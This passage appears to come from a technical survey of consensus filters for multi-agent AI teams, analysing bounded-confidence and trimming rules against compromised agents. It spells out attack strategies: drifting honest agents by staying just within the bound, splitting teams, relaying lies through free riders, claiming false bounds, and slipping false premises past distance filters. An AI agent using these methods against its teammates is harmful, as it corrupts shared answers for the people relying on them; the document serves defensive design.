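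Kurz (2014), in *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics*, uses a similar method to split a chain of agents spaced exactly ε apart. For example, it splits five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with ε = 0.2, who would reach agreement if left alone. Suppose E states 0.2 in the first round. The middle agent averages 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and moves down to 0.35. The agent at 0.6 ignores E's message, which is more than ε away, and stays where it is. The gap between these two agents is now 0.25, which exceeds ε, so the team splits into groups of three and two. E's message was identical to an honest agent's opinion, so a filter based on distance alone could not have removed it without removing the honest one too.

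Separated groups cannot rejoin by themselves, but Kurz notes that one strategic agent can bring the others to consensus from any starting opinions. Its messages pull the groups together until they are within range of each other. A trusted agent could use the same method to repair a split.

Hostile agents can also keep honest agents apart while the honest agents still accept each other's messages. In one example, ε = 0.31, two honest agents start at 0.35 and 0.65, and two hostile agents stay fixed at 0.05 and 0.95. Every round, the lower honest agent averages 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65 and stays at 0.35, while the upper one averages 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 and stays at 0.65. Without the hostile agents, the two would meet at 0.5 in one round. They would also meet there without the filter, because each would then include the hostile message it now ignores, which balances the one it accepts.

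A single hostile agent that can send separate messages can produce the same result by telling one honest agent 0.05 and the other 0.95. The two honest agents still read each other in every round, so this is not fragmentation in the usual sense. Lorenz explains that final opinions in an entirely honest group are either equal or more than ε apart, so a lasting disagreement smaller than ε, like this one, is a sign of interference.

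However, the two fixed hostile agents only have an effect if they are within range of an honest agent. If the honest agents had started at 0.37 and 0.63, each hostile opinion would have been 0.32 from the nearest honest agent, which is out of range, and the honest agents would have agreed on 0.5 in the next round.

Teams that already agree are much harder to divide. Kurz points out that honest agents with the same opinion stay together whatever a strategic agent tells the whole group, because they all average the same numbers. If E can send separate messages, it can tell some of them x + ε and the others x − ε. With m hostile agents and n honest ones, the gap between the two groups then grows toward a limit of 2mε/n. For one hostile agent and four honest ones, that limit is half of ε, so the honest agents stay in range of each other. An attacker needs more than one compromised agent for every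 two honest ones to split a team that agrees.

A single agent also has less power in a large group. Kurz gives an example with two camps of 6,400 agents each and a middle group of 80. Whatever one strategic agent states during the first ten rounds, the middle group stays in range of both camps and the camps stay out of range of each other.

### Independent evidence

Nothing in the rule itself pulls the honest agents back after E has moved them. Suppose that in each round they also get evidence about the true value τ, for example by counting part of the jar again. The evidence weight α is the share of the update that comes from this evidence:

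x(t+1) = (1 − α) · (average of all opinions within ε, its own included) + α · τ

The idea comes from the same literature. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) attributes it to a 2006 paper by Hegselmann and Krause on "truth seekers", in which each agent may have its own evidence weight. An agent with a weight of zero follows the original rule.

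Suppose again that the honest agents agree and E always states x + ε. Let p = m/(n + m) be the hostile share of the messages. The peer average is then x + pε. If the honest agents' error is e = x − τ, their error in the next round is (1 − α)(e + pε). It stops growing when the old and new errors are equal:

e = (1 − α)pε/α

With α = 0.5, p = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.04. With evidence, E can gain at most 0.04 in total, however long it continues, whereas without evidence it gained 0.04 every round without limit.

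How much the filter helps depends on the evidence weight. The next table gives the lasting error for τ = 0.3, four honest agents and one hostile agent. Without a filter, E causes the most error by always stating 1.

| Evidence weight α | Lasting error without a filter | Lasting error with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
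| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The filter cuts the error by two-thirds when evidence is strong, but doesn't change the final error when the evidence weight is 0.05. In that case the formula would give 0.76, which is more than the scale allows, so E draws the team upward until its own message reaches 1, then keeps sending 1.

The calculation assumes that all the honest agents are in range of one another. If an honest agent's only peer in range is E, p is one half, and the error for α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Su and colleagues prove a more general limit for agents drawn to a fixed value with weight α. Without random error, the agents end within (1 − α)ε/α of that value, or 0.20 with the same numbers. This is the formula above with p = 1, as if every message were hostile. The proof requires only that each message an agent accepts is within ε of its own opinion, so the limit holds for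 any number of hostile messages, whether or not the honest agents agree.

All these limits apply to the distance from whatever value the evidence supports. If an attacker falsifies the evidence, the team stays close to the false value. If only some agents consult the falsified source, the team can split. By the theorem of Su and colleagues, two groups end up out of range of each other if their sources differ by more than ε plus twice the limit. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, that threshold is 0.6.

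An agent's attachment to its own first answer can also limit how far E moves it from that answer. In the averaging model of Abedini and colleagues, which has no confidence bound, a stubborn attacker cannot fully take over agents who keep some weight on their own view. The outcome is a "weighted tug-of-war" between the attacker's opinion and theirs. This attachment does not correct a first answer that was wrong.

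### Choosing the bound

Both the drift per round and the lasting error are proportional to ε, so a narrower bound always reduces them, but it also makes the team more likely to fragment. The table below shows both effects for four honest agents and one hostile agent. The last column assumes no attacker and no evidence, with first answers drawn uniformly at random from the whole scale.

| ε | Drift in three rounds, no evidence | Lasting error with α = 0.5 | Chance that the honest agents agree |
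|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 81.3% |

Without evidence, no setting in the table both gets the honest agents to agree and limits how far a hostile agent can move them. At ε = 0.5 the honest agents usually agree, but one hostile agent can move them by nearly a third of the scale within an ordinary debate. At ε = 0.1 it can move them by only 0.06, but they almost never agree.

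A narrow bound does much less harm when agents have evidence. If the evidence is accurate and there is no attacker, each round reduces the largest error among honest agents by at least the share α, so even separated groups converge to τ. But in that case the agents don't need one another. The lasting error given by the formula is smallest at ε = 0, where each agent ignores its peers and relies only on its own evidence.

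Listening to peers is worth the risk only if an agent's own evidence is incomplete or unreliable. *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (Riegler and Douven, 2009) summarises simulations without attackers in which each agent's evidence contained random errors. Groups that gave more weight to their peers ended closer to the truth on average, although they took longer to get near it. A high α, which gives the best protection against E, would have made these groups less accurate.

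The useful range for ε therefore depends on the size of the honest agents' errors. If their estimates typically differ by 0.1, a bound of 0.2 admits most of the messages that could help average out those errors. Raising the bound to 0.4 would admit few more honest messages but double the distance E can move the team each round.

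## Simulations with radicals and deceitful campaigners

A small team whose honest agents already agree is an easy target for an attacker. Several researchers have simulated a harder case, in which dozens of honest agents start with scattered opinions and interact with a group that never changes its opinion. These simulations show which lies a distance filter stops, and how agents without evidence of their own can help spread a lie despite the filter.

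### Radicals with a fixed opinion

In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014), Hegselmann spaced 50 "normal" agents evenly over the opinion scale and added between 1 and 50 radicals, who always state R = 0.9. The normals follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule and have no evidence. Hegselmann counted how many normals ended at the radicals' position for each ε from 0.01 to 0.5, in steps of 0.01. The same equations describe one charismatic leader whose opinion counts m times. In a team of AI agents, they would also cover an attacker who posts the same message under m names.

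Adding radicals sometimes reduced the number of converts. In one range of ε, the number of converts fell steadily as the radical group grew. In another range, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger group suddenly converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer.

Three honest agents are enough to reproduce the decline. Suppose they guess 300, 500 and 700 disks, the bound is 240, and one hostile agent insists on 900. The agent at 700 averages 500, 700 and 900, so it stays at 700, within the bound of the agent at 500. It then gradually draws the other two upward. From the ninth round on, all three include 900 in their averages, and they converge on it. With two hostile agents, the agent at 700 averages 500, 700, 900 and 900 and moves to 750 in the first round. The agent at 500 doesn't move, and the gap of 250 exceeds the bound. The hostile agents therefore win over only one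 agent, while the other two settle on 450. Those two escape only because the stronger pull splits the honest team.

Hegselmann ran each setting only once, always from the same evenly spaced start, and warned that this regularity might hide effects of the clumps in random starts. He later found that the basic model's transitions are chaotic, so a single run is weak evidence about any particular ε. Even spacing can also cause rounding errors. In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, Hegselmann and Krause (2015) showed that these errors often corrupt the first update, and chose an evenly spaced start that avoids them.

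The main effect persists with random starts. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, found it with R = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. Wu and Guo (2024), in *Modeling Misinformation Spread in a Bounded Confidence Model*, found it at a bound of 0.4, averaging over 50 random starts per setting. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied rival stubborn groups and reported many cases in which the most successful group was of moderate size and held a position between the center and the extremes.

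### Truth-seekers and campaigners

Hegselmann's normals have no way of finding the truth, so his model shows only whom they follow. Douven and Hegselmann added evidence to the model, which makes theirs the closest existing study of a distance filter against deceitful agents. Their "truth-seekers" follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with an evidence weight of α, and their "campaigners" always state the same falsehood, R.

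The paper distinguishes two aims a campaigner may have. A misinformation campaign tries to make others adopt R, while a disinformation campaign only has to keep them from believing τ. With τ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and campaigners at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, no truth-seeker ever adopted R. Conversions began only under extreme conditions, such as R = 0.11 with α around 0.05. Keeping truth-seekers from the truth was much easier, especially when R was close to τ. However, the paper counts an agent as believing the truth only if it ends within 0.001 of τ, so a disinformation campaign can count as successful even when the agent's error is harmless.

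Douven and Hegselmann measured the size of the error in an accuracy experiment with 50 truth-seekers, whose first opinions were random. They set τ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5. One condition had no campaigners, and the other three had 25 each. They ran each condition 1,000 times and, in each run, summed the squared errors of all truth-seekers over 50 time steps. They later repeated the experiment with bounds that change during the run. The table gives the average totals.

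| Campaigners state | Total squared error, fixed ε = 0.2 | Total squared error, changing bounds |
|---|---|---|
| No campaigners | 15.78 | 15.76 |
| 0.3 | 21.54 | 15.64 |
| 0.5 | 15.85 | 15.79 |
| 0.7 | 15.83 | 16.10 |

With a fixed bound, campaigners at 0.5 and 0.7 made no statistically significant difference. The filter removed these blatant falsehoods but not the subtler one at 0.3. About 12.2 of each error total comes from the random first opinions, which no filter can change. Excluding that part, campaigners at 0.3 raised the error from about 3.6 to 9.4, a larger proportional increase than in the totals.

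The update rule predicts this increase. Let p be the campaigners' share of the messages, here 25 out of 75. If all truth-seekers are in range of one another and of the campaigners, their error stops changing at

e = (1 − α) · p · (R − τ) / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − p))

This is the earlier calculation for a hostile agent with evidence on the other side, except that the hostile message now stays fixed instead of keeping a distance of ε from the group. For R = 0.3 it gives a steady error of 0.05. Squaring that and summing over 50 agents and 50 time steps gives a predicted increase of 6.25, compared with an observed increase of 5.76. The shortfall probably comes from the first rounds, when campaigners at 0.3 also pull opinions between 0.3 and 0.5 down toward the truth. For a second experiment with 15 campaigners instead of 25, the formula predicts an increase of 3.5, and the observed increase was 3.35.

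The formula also explains why campaigners at 0.5 failed. To keep their influence, they would have to hold the truth-seekers at 0.2, but that is 0.3 away from the campaigners' position and outside the bound. The evidence therefore draws the truth-seekers out of the campaigners' range.

The campaigners in this experiment did not adapt. If they had always stated a value 0.2 above the group's opinion, the lasting error would have been 0.067 instead of 0.05, and the squared error almost 80% larger. The harm can also develop in far fewer than 50 rounds. A team of three with one compromised agent has the same hostile share as the experiment, one third. If the two honest agents start at the truth and the third keeps stating a value 0.2 above it, their error is 0.033 after one round and 0.048 after three.

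Douven and Hegselmann report that subtle campaigners did the most damage across a range of settings, except when α was very low. At that setting, truth-seekers nearly ignored the evidence and were scattered over the scale, so campaigners close to the truth made them more accurate by gathering them near it.

The paper notes that its equations do not determine who is right. The agents who never move could be scientists who have found the truth, and the "truth-seekers" could be conspirators steering toward a false value. In that case, the two harmless conditions in the table would show the filter silencing a correct minority, which counts as a success in the simulations only because the fixed agents are labeled as liars.

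### Free riders

Douven and Hegselmann also introduced "free riders", who average the opinions within ε like everyone else but use no evidence of their own. They do not try to deceive the others. An AI agent that only summarises or edits what its teammates write, without documents or tools of its own, would be in a similar position.

Free riders can connect truth-seekers to campaigners whom the truth-seekers cannot hear. In one set of runs, 50 truth-seekers, 50 free riders and 30 campaigners interact, with τ = 0.1, R = 0.7 and α = 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the campaigners reach only agents with opinions above 0.5. Free riders who start lower soon join the truth-seekers, and all the truth-seekers arrive at the truth. At ε = 0.4, the campaigners reach agents with opinions down to 0.3. The free riders hear both sides and stay between them, and the truth-seekers hear the free riders.

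Applying the update rule to the second case puts the free riders at about 0.38 and the truth-seekers at about 0.19. The campaigners have nearly doubled the truth-seekers' estimate, even though the two groups are 0.51 apart, well outside the bound. At ε = 0.34, identical settings led to either outcome, depending on the random start.

In the authors' counts, 10 free riders prevented the truth-seekers from reaching the truth almost as often as 50 did, partly because the counts don't measure the size of the error. In the example with ε = 0.4, having 10 free riders instead of 50 would reduce the truth-seekers' error from about 0.095 to 0.035, but both errors are far above the limit of 0.001.

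The accuracy measure changes with the number of free riders, but how much depends heavily on the settings. With 15 campaigners at 0.3, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, adding 50 free riders raised the total squared error only from 19.13 to 19.45. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.25, it rose from 38.45 to 43.18. In these runs the truth-seekers could hear the campaigners directly, so the free riders added to an existing influence.

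A further test kept the total at 90 agents and tried every mix of the three types, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.25. Truth-seekers reached the truth even when campaigners vastly outnumbered them, provided there were few free riders. When free riders made up a sizeable share, very few campaigners were enough to prevent this. Each mix was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that campaigners need intermediaries to influence agents close to the truth. With R = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, campaigners are 0.2 from the truth, which is twice the bound.

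Wu and Guo found a similar effect with "fence-sitters", who average only the opinions on whichever side of 0.5 has more agents. Fence-sitters pulled many honest agents onto the wrong side of 0.5 and ended up even closer to the falsehood themselves.

A filter that checks only the distance between the sender's and receiver's opinions cannot detect this relay, since every message along the chain is within the bound. A designer could weaken the relay by giving each agent its own evidence, or by having agents that lack evidence forward messages without adding an opinion.

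### Bounds that agents copy from their peers

An agent with a fixed bound stays equally open to a subtle liar throughout the exchange. Douven and Hegselmann therefore tested "confidence dynamics", in which each agent also replaces its bound with the average of the bounds, including its own, of the agents it can hear. Campaigners have a bound of zero because they listen to nobody, so honest agents who hear them become more selective.

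This nearly eliminated the damage in the accuracy experiment. Each truth-seeker started with a random bound between 0 and 0.4, so the average was 0.2 as before. With campaigners at 0.3, the total error fell from 21.54 to 15.64, about the same as with no campaigners. Protection comes quickly because when a third of the messages come from agents with a bound of zero, the average bound falls by a third in one round, from 0.2 to 0.13. Truth-seekers with an error of 0.05 are 0.15 away from campaigners at 0.3, so after one such round a typical truth-seeker ignores them.

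With τ = 0.65, campaigners at 0.75 and an average starting bound of 0.1, virtually no truth-seekers reached the truth when bounds were fixed, but virtually all did when bounds could change, again showing the same contrast. In Hegselmann's 2014 simulations without evidence, shrinking bounds also protected the normals, because the whole group suddenly converted only if the starting bound was much wider.

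Changing bounds brought no benefit against distant campaigners. The total error was slightly higher with campaigners at 0.7 (16.10) than without campaigners (15.76). With τ = 0.65 and campaigners at 0.9, truth-seekers reached the truth slightly more often under fixed bounds than under changing bounds.

Free riders fared worse than truth-seekers under changing bounds. In one example with 25 truth-seekers, 20 free riders and 10 campaigners, nobody reached the exact truth under a fixed bound. Under changing bounds, all the truth-seekers and most free riders did, but the remaining free riders adopted the campaigners' falsehood. In two of the three settings explored systematically, more free riders joined the campaigners with changing bounds than with fixed ones, and the third showed hardly any difference. Free riders could also still hurt truth-seekers. In the setting where free riders had done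 the most harm, their number explained 27% of the variation in the truth-seekers' error with changing bounds, up from 19% with fixed ones, although the paper gives two different values of α for these runs.

The authors searched a grid of settings without campaigners and found none in which changing bounds significantly affected accuracy. Honest agents who copy one another's bounds make them more alike but have no reason to narrow them on average. Narrow bounds do reduce accuracy in an honest group, however. In a separate set of 1,000 runs without campaigners, where each agent kept its own randomly chosen ε and α, agents with wider bounds were more accurate. This effect was a little over a third as strong as that of a higher evidence weight.

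The most elaborate version also lets agents copy their peers' evidence weights, each at its own speed. Douven and Hegselmann ran it 1,000 times for each of 36 combinations of campaigners and free riders. Agents slow to change their evidence weight tended to be more accurate, particularly in groups with many free riders and campaigners, while those slow to change their bound tended to be less accurate, particularly when there were many campaigners. This suggests that an agent should be slow to change its evidence weight but let its bound tighten, though Douven and Hegselmann do not make a general recommendation. They expect an arms race in which liars switch between subtle and blatant falsehoods as their targets adapt.

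The simulations also did not test a weakness in the mechanism. The campaigners lie about τ but reveal their true bound of zero. A more thorough liar could claim a wide bound, and honest agents who copied it would become more open. An attacker who wants to split a team could instead truthfully report a bound of zero. One such agent, in range of four honest agents, reduces their average bound by a fifth each round and nearly halves it in three rounds. If the honest agents' opinions are still far apart by then, the team fragments. Estimating a peer's openness from how far its opinion has moved would make a false bound harder to claim, but would not stop an attacker whose bound really is zero.

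### Extremists at both ends

*How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) shows how a wide bound, which a designer might choose to avoid fragmentation, can let extremists win over a moderate majority when none of the moderates has evidence. The paper simulates populations of 200 to 1,000 agents who meet in pairs. The agents at the two ends of the scale are extremists with very narrow bounds, and everyone else starts with a wider one. In the main model, a meeting changes both opinions and bounds, influence depends on how far the two agents' ranges overlap, and agents with narrow bounds are more persuasive. The paper's scale runs from −1 to 1, so the bounds below are half the published values.

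In one run with a starting bound of 0.2, only 4% of the moderates joined the extremists. In a run with a bound of 0.6, nearly all of them split between the two ends. In a run with a bound of 0.7 and only 10% extremists, divided equally between the ends, 98% of the moderates moved to the same end. In another run with the same settings but a different random start, all but one of the moderates ended up in the centre.

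The takeover happens after the moderates have almost reached agreement. They gather near the middle while their bounds shrink. If the cluster is slightly off centre, it loses contact with the farther extreme but stays within range of the nearer one. The nearer extremists then pull individual moderates toward them, and the majority pulls these agents back but shifts a little each time. A small random imbalance decides which extreme remains in range, so opposing extremists do not cancel each other out for long.

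Deffuant and colleagues also tested three simpler rules. With a constant bound, a single extreme took over when the moderates' bound was around 0.5. Above 0.6, the moderates could hear both extremes and stayed in the middle. When agents averaged their bounds at each meeting, a single extreme could still take over at starting bounds above 0.55. Under the third rule, each agent's bound shrank quickly regardless of its partners' bounds, so the extremists soon fell out of range. As a result, a single extreme never took over, and a split between the two extremes became very rare.

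These results make wide bounds less attractive for small teams. A bound of about 0.58 usually keeps five scattered honest agents connected at the start. In the constant-bound simulations, that value lies between the region where one extreme takes over and the region where opinion stays near the centre. The comparison is loose because the simulated populations are much larger than a small team and have far more time than a three-round debate allows.

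### Contacts that the filter cannot block

Another way to prevent fragmentation is to exempt some messages from the filter. Wu and Guo give each of 50 honest agents a few "offline" contacts, such as relatives or colleagues, whom it listens to however far their opinions are from its own. Half of each update comes from these contacts and half from agents within the bound. Between 10 and 50 "paid posters" always state 0, on a scale where 0 is the falsehood and 1 is the truth. They exist only online, so none can be an offline contact.

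At bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, the contacts kept almost every honest agent from ending within 0.01 of the falsehood. At 0.3 and 0.4 they did not, and adding posters now increased the number of agents who were completely misled. The contacts had closed the gaps that would otherwise have cut some agents off from the posters' influence. The honest agents always reached consensus, so either all of them ended at the falsehood or none did.

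Narrow bounds also protected the group less than the count of completely misled agents suggests. In one run with 50 posters and a bound of 0.1, the group ended near 0.5, undecided between truth and falsehood. When Wu and Guo also gave the agents evidence, the group in the same setting agreed on the truth. With evidence, almost no agents were completely misled at bounds up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the number rose rapidly once there were more than 30 posters.

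One reason may be the form of the evidence. Wu and Guo use Bayes' rule, which in their setting multiplies an agent's odds in favour of the truth by 1.5 for each message about the true state. This barely moves an agent whose opinion is close to 0, whereas the fixed weight on τ in Douven and Hegselmann's model moves the agents farthest from τ the most.

In a team of AI agents, guaranteed contacts would preserve honest communication only if the designer knew which agents to trust. If an honest agent has two such contacts and an attacker compromises one, that contact supplies a quarter of every update the honest agent makes, however far apart their opinions are.

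### From numbers to written arguments

In all of these simulations, every number within the bound has a fixed effect on the receiver. A language model might change its answer completely after reading a good argument for a distant answer, or ignore a poor argument for a close one, and the simulations cannot show how often either happens. "Subtle" in these studies means numerically close to the truth, but a hostile agent in a real team could get past a distance filter by stating the receiver's own number and attaching a false premise or an instruction that causes harm later.

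The simulations probably also understate what a team loses by filtering, because Douven and Hegselmann's truth-seekers all receive accurate evidence directly. If only one agent in a team has read a document, its message may be the others' only access to that evidence. Douven and Hegselmann themselves list two other simplifications: agents discuss only one issue, and the model leaves open how they turn evidence into an opinion.

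Finally, the simulations take the distance between two opinions as given. In the jar example, the guess of 420 disks is closer to 300 than to 560 if distance means the difference, but closer to 560 if it means the ratio. A filter would therefore admit different peers depending on the measure chosen, though both measures preserve the order of the guesses. *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021) argues that opinions are subject to different types of measurement error than physical quantities, and that researchers should check a model's sensitivity to them before using real data. In a follow-up, *Propagation of measurement error in opinion dynamics models* (2022), a type of error called distortion made the Deffuant model's predictions wrong by up to 80%. Errors in scoring the distance between written answers would likewise affect which messages a filter admits.

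## Theorems on rival filters: trimming, clipping and shrinking thresholds

The distance filter comes from models of people who disagree honestly. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on a harder problem where several machines must agree on a number even though some are faulty or hostile. They have proved theorems about their filters that hold whatever the hostile machines send. As before, figures without a named author come from applying the rules by hand.

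### Dropping the highest and lowest values

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) sets two conditions for tasks such as synchronising clocks or combining sensor readings. The honest machines must end within a chosen small distance of one another, and each must end inside the range of the honest starting values, a condition called validity. A distance filter can fail the first condition if the honest machines fragment into separate groups, and the second if their values slowly drift out of that range.

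Their solution is a trimming filter. In every round each machine sends its value to all the others and collects the values it receives, together with its own. It discards the m highest and the m lowest, where m is the largest number of compromised machines the designer wants to withstand, and averages the rest. (If m is above 1, it averages only the lowest remaining value and every m-th one after it.)

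To see why this satisfies validity, suppose that a value above every honest value survives the trimming. The m values discarded from the top were at least as high, so compromised machines must have sent all m + 1 of these values. But there are at most m compromised machines, so no value above the honest range can survive, and by the same argument no value below it can. An average of values inside the honest range also lies inside it, so the highest honest value never rises from one round to the next, and the lowest never falls.

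Once the honest agents agree, their range is a single point, so no hostile message can move them. This prevents the drift that a distance filter allows.

Dolev and his co-authors also prove that the honest spread at least halves each round if the total number of machines is at least 3m + 1. For five agents, one of them compromised, their formula gives a threefold reduction each round. Honest answers that start scattered over the whole scale are therefore within 0.04 of one another after three rounds, the length of an ordinary debate.

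The same limit applies to every algorithm. Anand and Pappas, who tried trimming on language-model agents, cite the classical result that N agents, B of them compromised, can reach exact agreement on a complete graph, where everyone can message everyone, only if N ≥ 3B + 1. This means more than two honest agents for each compromised one. Exact agreement can also take B + 1 rounds or more.

A three-agent debate with one compromised member is below this limit. Suppose the honest agents hold 0.3 and 0.7, and E repeats each one's own opinion back to it. Each honest agent has two copies of its own value and one of the other's. Trimming one value at each end leaves the middle one, which is its own, so neither agent ever moves. If E had to send the same value to both, they would find the same middle value and agree after one round.

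These results assume synchronised rounds. If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, a slow machine looks like a dead one, and the version by Dolev and colleagues needs more than five times as many machines as there are faulty ones.

### Both filters on the same numbers

Suppose four honest agents hold the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and the agent at 0.45 is the receiver. The distance filter uses ε = 0.2, and the trimming filter drops the lowest and highest values.

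If E states 0.95, the distance filter drops that message and keeps all the honest ones, so the receiver moves to 0.488, the average of the honest values. The trimming filter drops both 0.95 and the honest 0.40, so the receiver moves to 0.517.

If E states 0.64, that value is 0.19 from the receiver's and passes the distance filter, so the receiver moves to 0.518. The trimming filter drops 0.64 because it is the highest value, although it is only 0.04 above an honest one, and the receiver again moves to 0.517. The two filters do equally well in the first round and differ only if E keeps repeating its message.

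| Rule | E states 0.95: after 1 round | After 10 rounds | E states 0.64: after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Distance filter, ε = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Trimming, one at each end | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Trimming discards honest messages in every round, even when no agent is hostile. With five agents and m = 1, it removes two of the five values, and at least one of them is honest. In the jar example, trimming brings all four honest agents to 447 disks in a single round, while the distance filter with ε = 0.15 brought them to 405, much closer to the true count of 400. But trimming does limit the damage. As long as E sends everyone the same number, the result lies between 360 and 447 whatever that number is, and E cannot move it afterwards. Trimming also doesn't produce a split like the one at ε = 0.13.

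Anand and Pappas point out that a hostile value can survive trimming by staying inside the honest range. If E states 0.58 in the example above, the filter drops the honest 0.60 and keeps E's message. The result, 0.51, is still between the honest starting values, which is all that validity guarantees. If one honest agent is right and its answer is the lowest, trimming discards it every time.

To set a distance filter, the designer has to estimate how far apart honest answers usually are, whereas a trimming filter requires an upper limit on the number of compromised agents. Setting that limit too high is safe as long as the team is large enough, though the filter then discards more honest messages. Setting it too low is unsafe. If a second compromised agent joins E at 0.95 and the filter still drops one value at each end, the receiver moves to 0.625, above every honest starting value, and later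 rounds take the team toward 0.95. The distance filter would have ignored both messages. An attacker who can post under several names is therefore a much greater threat to a trimming filter than one who controls a single agent.

### When agents read only some of their peers

In a large team, designers may want each agent to read only a few others, because processing each message takes a language model time and money. The version of trimming for such networks is called W-MSR, for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". Each agent drops up to F values above its own and up to F below it, where F is the largest number of compromised peers any honest agent may have. It averages the remaining values with its own.

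On a sparse network, this rule can keep agents from agreeing even when there is no attacker. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this kind of stalemate. For example, eight honest agents might form two groups of four, with one group holding 0.3 and the other 0.7. Each agent reads the other three members of its group and one partner in the other group. With F = 1, every agent drops the one value that differs from its own as a possible attack and keeps its own value.

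This network is well connected by the usual measure, since disconnecting it requires removing four agents. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) note in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* that such measures are inadequate for trimming filters. These filters have the advantage of using only local information, whereas many other methods require every agent to know the whole network.

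The right measure is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, every agent has one neighbour outside its group of four, so the network is only 1-robust. W-MSR guarantees agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, which here means 3-robust.

Extra links can achieve this. If each agent reads three members of the other group instead of one, it has six neighbours. Of any two non-overlapping sets of agents, the smaller has at most four members. Each of them has at most three neighbours inside the set and so at least three outside, which makes the network 3-robust. An agent at 0.3 now receives 0.7 three times, drops one of these values and averages the other two with four copies of 0.3. It moves to 0.43, the agents at 0.7 move to 0.57, and the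 gap falls from 0.40 to 0.13.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma that helps explain the number 2F + 1. If every agent in an r-robust network loses up to k incoming messages, the network remains (r − k)-robust. W-MSR removes at most 2F messages per agent, so a (2F + 1)-robust network remains at least 1-robust, which means information from at least one agent can reach all the others. A filter that drops only the F worst messages needs only (F + 1)-robustness to keep this property.

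The distance filter, by contrast, can drop any number of messages, so adding links cannot guarantee that honest agents stay in contact. In the jar example with ε = 0.13, D discards all four peers' messages even though every agent can read every other.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that for any F above zero, some 2F-robust networks fail. If attackers have to send everyone the same value, *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a more refined robustness condition that is both necessary and sufficient. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) reports that checking this condition is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. This difficulty hardly matters for small teams. For example, five agents who all read one another are 3-robust, which is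 enough for one compromised member.

On some networks, no filter can rule out a large error. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) gives an example with two large groups, joined by one honest link and by a hostile agent linked to both. Everyone in the first group holds 0. In one case, the second group also holds 0, and the hostile agent imitates a whole group that holds 1. In the other, the second group holds 1, and the hostile agent imitates a group that holds 0. The first group can't distinguish the two cases, because in both it sees one neighbouring group at 0 and another at 1. But the honest average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so any rule must produce a large error in at least one of them.

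### A radius that shrinks

Distance filters have also been used in decentralised machine learning, where several computers each train a model on private data, send its parameters to their neighbours and average what they receive. An attacker can send a poisoned model. Each model is a long list of numbers, and "distance" here means the straight-line distance between two lists.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, introduced a filter named BALANCE that is close to bounded confidence. Computer i accepts the model wⱼ of neighbour j only if

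‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ · e^(−κt/T) · ‖wᵢ‖

where t is the current round, T is the total number of rounds, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the list. With the default settings γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the radius shrinks from 30% to 11% of the size of the computer's own model. The computer then gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of those it accepted. The radius shrinks because honest models should grow more alike as training proceeds. If γ is too large, hostile models get in, and if κ is too large, the filter rejects honest ones.

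In the main tests, 4 of 20 computers were hostile and the task was to recognise handwritten digits. The highest error rate of any honest computer was 10% without an attack and at most 11% under the seven attacks in the main comparison. For computers that trained alone, it was 29%. With trimming applied to each parameter separately, one attack raised the error from 11% to 81%. This is consistent with the validity theorem, because honest models trained on different data differ in a great many parameters, and an attacker can probably do serious harm by sending values near the edge of the honest range in all of them at once.

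The theorem for BALANCE resembles the earlier result for agents with evidence, because each round of training pulls a model toward what its own data support. If the honest computers have similar data, each one ends near the best possible model. The bound on the remaining error does not depend on the number of attackers, but it includes a term proportional to γ. That term vanishes at γ = 0, where every computer ignores its peers, so the theorem does not show that using information from peers helps; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

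In the opinion model without evidence, a shrinking bound can stop drift by itself. If four honest agents agree, a fifth agent, E, is hostile, and ε = 0.2, then E can move the team by 0.04 in the first round. If ε halves each round, the later steps are 0.02, 0.01 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.08. The slower BALANCE schedule would still allow a drift of 0.27 over ten rounds, compared with 0.40 for a fixed bound. Setting the schedule in advance also prevents an attacker from changing the bound by reporting a false one, which is possible when agents copy bounds from one another.

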